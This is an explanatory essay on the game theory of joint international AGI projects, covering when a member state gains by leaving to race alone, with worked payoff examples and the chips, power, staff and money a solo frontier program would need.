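# When a Member Leaves a Joint AGI Project to Race Alone: Winner-Take-All Payoffs and Outside Options

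## Joint AGI projects and why a member might leave

A joint AGI project is a program in which several states develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) together and share control over it and the returns from it. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, but Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines it strictly in its working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). There, AGI is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans do, and do them more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. So far, joint projects to build it seem to exist only as proposals.

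A joint AGI project would let governments share the cost of training, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends hold. It could also include the few countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain. And its members would not have to race one another to build AGI.

A member might leave a joint project for the reward of reaching AGI first. Economists call the gain from being first a first-mover advantage. In most markets, competitors erode it over time. With AGI it might be far larger, because the first state to have it can use it to improve its weapons, economy and AI while the others still have nothing comparable. The winner's advantage is the gap between what the first state to reach AGI gets and what the others get. At the extreme, it becomes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage,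 a lead so great that its holder could dominate the world. Nobody knows whether AGI would confer one, but a government can be tempted to leave without being sure, and it may also worry that one of its partners is tempted to leave.

Racing also risks catastrophe, chiefly loss of control over a misaligned AI, which is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This would harm every state, whoever built the system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this danger among competing AI companies. In the model, the danger rises with capability, because a more capable AI is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all of them stood to gain. A state that leaves a joint project to race can therefore come second, or it can come first and still lose everything in a catastrophe,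 as would the partners it left.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought models its project on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that began building a global network of communications satellites in 1964. Nine states would found it. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany hold essential places in the semiconductor supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it likelier that China will join, and it would invite China as an ordinary member, on the presumption that Washington would refuse it as a founder. Ownership would look like this:

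| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% (half in equal parts per country, half by population) |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, on sale in stages |

Members invest and take profits in proportion to their equity. Votes are also proportional to equity, except that companies get none. The United States could make any ordinary decision by itself. Major decisions, such as which goals and values to build into the AI or when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

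In exchange, members agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead allows a member to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training), but only if the project approves and the member accepts oversight. The overseers check that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project can move the threshold as algorithms improve.

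The draft has no article on withdrawal, but its other terms imply consequences for leaving. A state that left and then trained above the threshold without permission would lose its vote, its share of the profits and a member's right to buy frontier chips. It would also lose "good standing", the status that entitles non-members to use the project's models and to trade in AI-related goods.

That loss would be greater for some founders than for others. Eight of them hold an average of just under 2 percent each, while the United States holds more than half and is also the founder best placed to go on alone. Forethought sets the American share so high for a similar reason. It thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States dominates anyway. It would spread data centres and pieces of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among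 the founders to guard against American defection. The note's author tentatively considers the scheme feasible and desirable, but has since grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

Other proposals differ in what the states would do together. Forethought grants that a United Nations project would have more legitimacy, but says it would be harder to bring about and more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a proposal for an international effort to control how soon more capable AI arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to stop advancing AI capabilities for a time, probably under American and Chinese leadership. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement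 to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

### When a coalition is stable

Economists have a standard test for whether a group of states will hold together. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised it for cartels in 1983, and about a decade later Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco were among those who applied it to environmental treaties. Call the group S, and write Vᵢ(S) for what state i gets when exactly the states in S cooperate, whether or not i is one of them. The test has two parts:

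- **Internal stability:** no member gains by leaving. For every member i, Vᵢ(S) ≥ Vᵢ(S without i).
- **External stability:** no outsider gains by joining. For every outsider j, Vⱼ(S) ≥ Vⱼ(S with j).

A joint AGI project is internally unstable if a member expects a higher payoff from leaving than from staying. The expected payoff from leaving is the member's outside option, which is the right-hand side of the internal condition.

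The test covers only moves by one state at a time, while all the others stay where they are. A project could pass it and still break up because two members left together to found a rival.

The same test can be applied to a climate treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten identical countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 3.5, and that each cut is worth 1 to every country, whether or not that country makes a cut itself. If all ten cut, each nets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A country that leaves gets 9, because it benefits from the other nine cuts at no cost to itself. The treaty therefore fails the internal condition, and continues to fail it as countries leave, until only four remain.

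Each of those four nets 0.5. If one more left, the remaining three would stop cutting, because a cut costs 3.5 and is worth only 3 to the three combined. The leaver would then get nothing, so it stays. No outsider joins either, because an outsider gets 4 without cutting and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. A treaty of four therefore passes both parts of the test, but it achieves far less than a treaty of ten would.

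### Why an AGI project is unlike a climate treaty

A state that leaves a joint AGI project to race alone hopes to finish ahead of the project. This differs from leaving a climate treaty, where the departing country hopes the treaty succeeds because it will still share in the benefits without contributing to them.

The remaining members of an AGI project therefore have much more at stake than those of a climate treaty. In the climate example, when one country leaves the treaty of ten, each remaining country loses 1 out of 6.5. If a member leaves an AGI project and wins, the remaining members could lose the entire winner's advantage.

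A member that leaves a joint AGI project is also easier to punish than a country that leaves a climate treaty. The project can deny the leaver profits, models and chips, whereas treaty members can't stop a country that leaves from benefiting from a cooler climate. Climate partners that punish a leaver by polluting more also suffer from the pollution. AGI partners don't need to threaten anything that would hurt them to carry out, because they become the leaver's rivals just by continuing their work.

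Outsiders also face a different choice than under the climate treaty, which they stay out of because they benefit from members' emissions cuts without making their own. Countries outside an AGI project would have little control over the technology, and Forethought thinks that at worst they would risk "total disempowerment". Many would presumably want to join, though the 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing makes staying out easier to accept. Keeping the members that could do well alone is harder than attracting outsiders.

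The climate comparison is still partly right, because caution benefits everyone. Like a polluter, a developer that speeds up gets all of the gain from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. Gan's model separates this free-riding from the contest for the prize. In the model, when three companies race, the most dangerous stretch of AI development lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When a common rule holds every company to the same slower pace, that stretch lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent. Gan removes the two causes in both orders and averages the results, finding that the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference between those probabilities. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share falls to 44 percent, and free-riding accounts for the larger part.

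The prize matters more when racing is more dangerous, in large part because of how Gan sets up the comparison. The companies race equally hard in both versions, so the prize must have a stronger pull in the more dangerous one to offset the greater danger. The inputs are illustrative and the players are companies, so the percentages are weak evidence about any actual group of states. Two points still carry over: a member weighing an exit can be motivated by both free-riding and the prize, and a remedy for free-riding does not reduce the pull of the prize.

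### Where matters stand in December 2026

No group of states appears to have started a joint AGI project. Companies build the frontier models, and most of the year's political effort has gone into calls to slow that work down, or "pace the frontier". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. States could do this without a joint project.

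In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Signing it commits nobody to slow down. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

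In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He also disclosed a training delay, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Gan's model, restraint by a single company does rather little to prevent catastrophe. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

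Firms in a pacing agreement, like members of a joint project, may be tempted to race ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each hide their latest progress for a while. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build by breaking the agreement, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, comes closer to a commitment. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Each company agrees to monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page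 pact "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". Gan points out that the pact is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The signers leave open whether laws should follow. The pact's commitments apply to American companies, so it does not oblige any state to share AGI with others or to refrain from building it alone.

Governments have talked and reached some narrow agreements. In late September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay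 involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Washington was meanwhile tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

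## The payoff comparison between staying and leaving

Eight quantities determine whether a member gains by leaving, and so whether the joint project is internally stable. Two are probabilities of catastrophe, because the joint project could also lose control of what it builds. The example values are in arbitrary units and are not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The member's chance of arriving first if it goes alone | varies |
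| W | Payoff from arriving first | 100 |
| L | Payoff to a state that a rival beats to AGI | 10 |
| S | The member's share of the joint project's value | 40 |
| c | Cost of a solo program | 5 |
| r | Chance of catastrophe in a race | 0.15 |
| j | Chance of catastrophe in the joint project | 0.05 |
| D | Loss to each state from a catastrophe | 100 |

In the stability test, S stood for a group of states. From here on it is a payoff.

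### The exit condition

A member that stays gets S if there is no catastrophe and loses D if there is one. Its expected payoff is:

(1 − j)S − jD = 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33

A member that leaves gets W if it arrives first and L if it doesn't, so its expected prize is pW + (1 − p)L. It collects the prize only if the race doesn't end in catastrophe, and it pays for its solo program either way. At even odds (p = 0.5), leaving is worth:

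(1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L] − rD − c = 0.85 × 55 − 0.15 × 100 − 5 = 26.75

This is the member's outside option. The member leaves if its outside option exceeds its payoff from staying, which gives the exit condition:

(1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L] − rD − c > (1 − j)S − jD

At even odds, the member in the example stays, although the race offers a larger average prize (55) than the project does (40). Racing triples the risk of catastrophe, from 5 to 15 percent, which cancels that advantage, and the leaver also has to pay for its own program.

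The break-even odds are the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = {[(1 − j)S − jD + rD + c] / (1 − r) − L} / (W − L)

In the example, a member does better by leaving if it expects its chance of winning alone to exceed p*, which is about 0.58. A member with no chance of winning would get −11.5 by leaving. Even a member certain to win would get only 65, because its victory would still carry a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning based on both sides' computing power, talent and money.

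The project can raise the break-even odds by giving a member a larger share. If the share rises from 40 to 50, staying is worth 42.5 and the break-even odds rise to 0.71.

Some published race models include similar payoffs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy AGI gets the prize if the system is aligned, shares in a global loss if it isn't, and pays a sunk investment cost in both cases. This payoff is roughly the left-hand side of the exit condition for a member certain to arrive first. The exit condition also includes the chance of coming second and, on the right-hand side, the value of staying in the project.

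### Whom a steeper prize tempts

A larger winner's advantage doesn't make leaving more attractive to every member. Suppose the winner's extra gain comes entirely at the loser's expense, so that W + L stays at 110. In a two-way race between the leaver and the rest of the project, the leaver's expected prize is then:

55 + (p − 0.5)(W − L)

Increasing the winner's advantage, W − L, by raising W and lowering L equally makes leaving more valuable to a member whose odds of winning are above one half and less valuable to one whose odds are below it. If W rises to 110 and L falls to 0, the value of leaving rises from 34.4 to 36.1 for a member with odds of 0.6 and falls from 19.1 to 17.4 for a member with odds of 0.4. At even odds, it stays at 26.75.

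The break-even odds fall only from 0.58 to 0.57, and making the prize steeper still would never push them below one half. (With n rivals and a fixed total prize, the dividing line is 1/n instead of one half.)

This result assumes that the winner's gain is the loser's loss, which fits military dominance better than economic growth. If W rose to 150 while L stayed at 10, leaving would become more attractive to every member with any chance of winning, and the break-even odds would fall to 0.37. But a more valuable AGI would presumably also be worth more to the joint project. If S also rose by half, from 40 to 60, the break-even odds would fall only to 0.53.

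### Leaving out of fear

So far the member has assumed that its partners will stay. If they leave to race and it stays, it has no solo program and is certain to lose. It saves the cost of a program, but its payoff is only 0.85 × 10 − 15 = −6.5.

Suppose the member has an even chance of winning if it leaves, whatever the others do, and let q be its estimate of the chance that they stay. Leaving is worth 26.75, and staying is worth 33q − 6.5(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.84, so the member leaves if q is lower than that, even though it would rather be in a working project than in a race.

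A member can therefore leave for gain or out of fear. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguished "offensive" from "defensive" incentives to defect. He thought that fear of being exploited was the main reason states enter arms races and conflicts that none of them wants. A member with odds above 0.58 leaves for gain alone. Members with much worse odds can leave out of fear. For example, a member with odds of 0.4 leaves if it thinks there is less than a 65 percent chance that the others will stay.

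A steeper prize lowers L, the payoff from losing, so a member has more to fear if its partners leave. With W at 110 and L at 0, a member with even odds of winning needs to be 87 percent confident in its partners to stay, up from 84 percent. A steeper prize can therefore make this member more likely to leave even if it doesn't increase what the member hopes to gain.

This confidence is harder to reach when a member has to rely on more partners. If two partners could each break the project by leaving, and they decide independently, each must be about 92 percent likely to stay for there to be an 84 percent chance that both stay. Voicing doubts about the others can also make them more likely to defect, as Jervis describes, because it gives them reason to expect the doubter to defect.

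Fear can likewise lead a state to leave even if it has no ambition to dominate anyone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

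Reducing the harm of being left behind reduces this fear. Jervis gives the example of a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He thought the guarantee would help people stay, even though it might have been expected to encourage departures. He believed many of them wanted to leave early only because they feared that everyone else would leave and that late leavers would get less for their homes. In the running example, if the project could guarantee a member a payoff of 10 instead of −6.5 when the others left, the confidence the member needs in order to stay would fall from 84 to 73 percent.

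### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists describe these two motives with two standard games, which differ in what a member would do if it were sure the others would stay.

In the example so far, it would stay too. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone, and then the others go hungry. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where no player gains by changing only its own choice. In one, everyone hunts the stag, and in the other, everyone chases rabbits. All the hunters prefer the stag, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in one another.

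Now suppose that a member can prepare in secret and leave before the others react, and that this head start raises its odds from 0.5 to 0.65. If all the members leave at once, nobody has a head start and the odds are even again. The payoffs to one member are then:

| The member's choice | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 33 | −6.5 |
| Leave without a head start | 26.75 | 26.75 |
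| Leave with a head start when the others stay | 38.2 | 26.75 |

With the head start, a member does better by leaving whatever the others do. If every member is in this position, they face a prisoner's dilemma: all of them leave and each gets 26.75, though each would have got 33 if all had stayed. Trust can't solve this, because a member that was certain its partners would stay would still leave. Only a change in the payoffs or the odds can keep a member in the project.

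Inspections that show each member what the others are doing may be enough to keep members from leaving in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if they take away the leaver's head start or lead to penalties.

Neither game applies if the members would be better off racing. In the example this happens when S is below about 33.4, because each member then gets less from the project than from a race at even odds. Game theorists call this a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock: two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding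 disaster. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, both do better by playing safely.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed evidence on whether gain or fear influences people more in a prisoner's dilemma. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that both "greed" and "fear" helped predict what players did. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. The two main ones separately varied what a player gained by exploiting a cooperator, what a cooperator lost to a defector, and how much better mutual cooperation was than mutual defection.

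The possible loss to a defector had no significant effect. The temptation mattered only when participants played several games with different payoffs. Most consistently, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid more relative to mutual defection. That would be a reason for a joint project to raise S. But the participants were students and online workers playing for money, so these experiments are weak evidence about governments facing the risk of catastrophe.

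### Which game describes the AI race

People who see the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma usually start from the size of the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes and disputes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because a state could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because a state that discovers a rival's finished AGI can't quickly build its own in retaliation.

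*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) adds that time won't make cooperation easier. Overfishing also starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone can see the fishery shrink as countries cheat, and there are many chances to punish them. A lead in AGI might be invisible to rivals and decide the race in a single round. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that states in such a race can't rely on trust and have to restructure the game.

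Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's military would also be a deadly threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's political order. If these dangers are large enough, a state that trusts its rival not to race would choose not to race either.

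In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, that side either gains W or, in a catastrophe, loses D. The race is a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if D equals W, but only 10 percent if D is nine times W.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) disputes the size of the prize for winning the race, because it isn't obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes US-China competition as a stag hunt in which the reward for cooperating comes partly from ordinary gains, such as trade and avoiding dangerous mistakes.

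Much of this dispute is about numbers. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that its prisoner's dilemma begins to turn into a stag hunt if racers are likely to lose control of what they build. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, but finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

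Several models can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the winner's advantage, multiplied by the extra chance of arriving first that a country gets by accelerating alone, exceeds the shared cost of the added risk. Otherwise they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma. For example, if the winner's advantage is 90 and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 0.65, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is below 13.5.

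*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas make racing the only stable outcome when the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find the same order in their model of two firms, with only racing at low risk, either racing or pacing at moderate risk, and only pacing at high risk.

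Cooperation may be hard even if the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that even far from perfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two numbers, contradicting their text.) With these payoffs, a state would hold back if it thought its rival more than 11 percent likely to do the same. The running example is also a trust dilemma, but a member at even odds needs 84 percent confidence that cooperation will be mutual, because the project is only slightly better than a race.

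Most of these models compare racing with pausing or going slowly, which makes defection look more tempting than it would be in a joint project. A state that breaks a pause may have no active competitor for a while, whereas a state that leaves a joint project has to beat partners who are still working. Suppose a pause gave each state the same payoff as the project, 33. A state that was sure to win by breaking the pause would do so, because it would get 65. The same state would stay in the joint project if leaving gave it only even odds against its partners. A joint project is therefore easier to keep together than a pause with the same payoffs, provided no member can build a decisive head start in secret.

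The members may also differ in how much they gain by leaving. If one member would have a 0.65 chance of winning a race and another 0.35, the stronger one leaves for gain, since leaving is worth 38.2 to it. The weaker one would get only 15.3 by leaving, so it prefers to stay if the stronger one stays. But if it expects the stronger one to leave, staying is worth −6.5 to it, so it leaves too.

### Risk attitudes, domestic politics and repeated play

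The exit condition compares average payoffs, so it doesn't account for how much riskier it is to leave. At even odds, the leaver in the example has a 42.5 percent chance of ending up with 95, the same chance of 5, and a 15 percent chance of −105. A member that stays has a 95 percent chance of 40. A cautious government would want better odds than 0.58 before leaving. Replacing each payoff with its value to the government can account for this caution. If the government values the winner's 100 at only 80, because the last gains in power matter less to it than the first, its break-even odds rise to 0.75. A desperate government may accept odds worse than 0.58.

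A cautious member can still have reason to leave, because staying carries the risk that the others will leave. Jervis notes that a hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions. Gächter and colleagues describe two sets of earlier experiments in which risk-averse people cooperated more when cooperating was less risky, while risk-seeking people did the opposite.

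The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker, but the leaders who decide may value the prize differently from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidential elections, held every four years, can reward choices that bring benefits soon over those that are better for the country in the long run. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors. A partner that sincerely intends to stay may have a different government before AGI arrives, so even a well-founded 84 percent can become outdated.

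Finally, the formula describes a single decision, although states would make it repeatedly while AGI was being developed. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because players can punish a defector in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI may end the game before anyone can do so. In one version of their model, countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, and cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Suppose that accelerating alone has an expected advantage of 9 when AGI arrives, after subtracting the expected loss from the added risk. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline pace needs to earn only 1 more per round than accelerating alone for both countries to stick to it. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to earn 9 more.

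Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can lead firms to hold back now. In Root's model, however, repeated play, the prospect of destabilizing new weapons, and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Repetition also changes the value of staying, because a member that stays this year can still leave next year, perhaps with more knowledge and better odds. A member whose exit condition fails today may therefore be waiting to leave later.

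## Which states could run a frontier AI program alone

A member's chance of winning is an input to the exit condition. A member that can't get enough chips or electricity has almost no chance, so it would do far better by staying, and its partners have little reason to believe it will race. It therefore makes sense to check whether a member could run a frontier program alone before estimating its odds.

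To run a frontier AI program alone, a state needs advanced chips, data centers with enough power, researchers, money, data, and freedom from another state's veto over any of these. One input can't easily make up for another, so a member's weakest input matters more than its average. For example, a state with plenty of money but no chips can't run a program. The member also has to assemble everything before the joint project finishes.

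### Racing, following and blocking

How much a state needs depends on what it wants to do after leaving. Racing to win, the outside option that the exit condition describes, is the most demanding.

A close follower stays some months behind the leader and copies what it can. This takes fewer chips, but the follower never collects W, so it gains by leaving only if L, the value of second place, is high. In the example L is 10, and a member with no chance of winning would need an L above 62 to do better by leaving. If its departure didn't make the others hurry, and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 percent, an L of about 45 would be enough.

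People disagree about how much a model slightly behind the frontier is worth. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that such a model is good enough for most uses, from manufacturing to health care, if it is widely used. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks a program that follows the frontier fails exactly when a country needs it. If the United States keeps its best systems for itself and a few favored buyers, followers can no longer study or imitate them. If it sells them freely, importing them is cheaper than running a program to follow them.

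A state can also block others by withholding something they need. The Netherlands could slow down everyone who needs new chips by banning exports of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Blocking wouldn't give a state AGI, but might get it better terms. In the example, a threat that raised the blocker's share from 40 to 50 would be worth 9.5 to it. Forethought says that if the United States prepared to go alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, sell them to China instead, or ban their citizens from working on American projects. Chatham House recommends that middle powers (influential countries that aren't superpowers) seek this kind of leverage by dominating one segment of the supply chain. Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the blocker, because its companies would lose sales and it needs AI chips too.

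### What a frontier program needs

Leicht has priced a frontier program for a group of allied countries that start without a leading AI company. It comes to roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to maintain public support, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
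| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that the chip and data center numbers might be off by a lot and trusts only their order of magnitude.

The plan needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. A Blackwell chip does the work of a little over two H100s, so the plan would take about 40 percent of that stock. World capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022, so this share would fall during the program.

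Most of the existing chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's data collection *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese report on the same data. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute.

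No state can make these chips by itself. MIRI describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. A newcomer would also be buying during a shortage. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a "binding constraint" on how fast anyone can add AI compute, and thinks the shortage gives Washington more leverage.

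Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt data center takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and roughly another year to reach full capacity. A German government that approved a site on the day it left a joint project would therefore wait about four and a half years for the whole facility. Even then, 100 megawatts is now too small for frontier training, and Leicht's plan needs 5 to 6 gigawatts.

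Grid connections cause much of the delay. The Carnegie study compiles figures from the International Energy Agency and local reports that show queues of up to seven years in Germany and Northern Virginia, five to seven years in the United Kingdom, and more than five years in Japan's Kanto region, which includes Tokyo. Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

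Leicht assumes a program would need about 3,000 staff, including about 150 senior researchers who would each cost $5–8 million a year. Most would have to come from existing frontier companies so that they bring those companies' methods with them. Leicht expects this to get harder as companies divide their secrets among smaller teams. AI agents already do much of the work inside these companies, and Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. A state that leaves the joint project could therefore recruit enough people and still lose access to AI agents it needs for much of the work.

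Rich governments could find money more easily than the other inputs. Leicht compares a budget of $500 billion over four years to special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. Still, that is $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht considers that comparison misleading, because those companies need most of their computers to serve customers, and a new program would have no customers at first. But Forethought expects a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade, which would cost twice Leicht's whole budget. If Forethought is right, a program on Leicht's scale would not keep up for long.

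Data is harder to compare across countries. Careful data selection can replace some computing power. The AI Index describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits this result to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but they lose this source of data if the stronger model's owner restricts access.

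A veto can make all of these inputs useless. Leicht recounts that in mid-2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. US allies lost access too, although the order wasn't aimed at them. Having part of the industry at home doesn't protect a government from such decisions. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count 137 elements in the AI supply chain and distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it operates. Neither connection by itself gives a government control. Swiss companies are linked to nine of the supply chain positions in the report, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one.

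### The United States and China

The United States comes closest to passing every part of the test. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, so the US government would have to run a solo program through these companies or take control of their machines.

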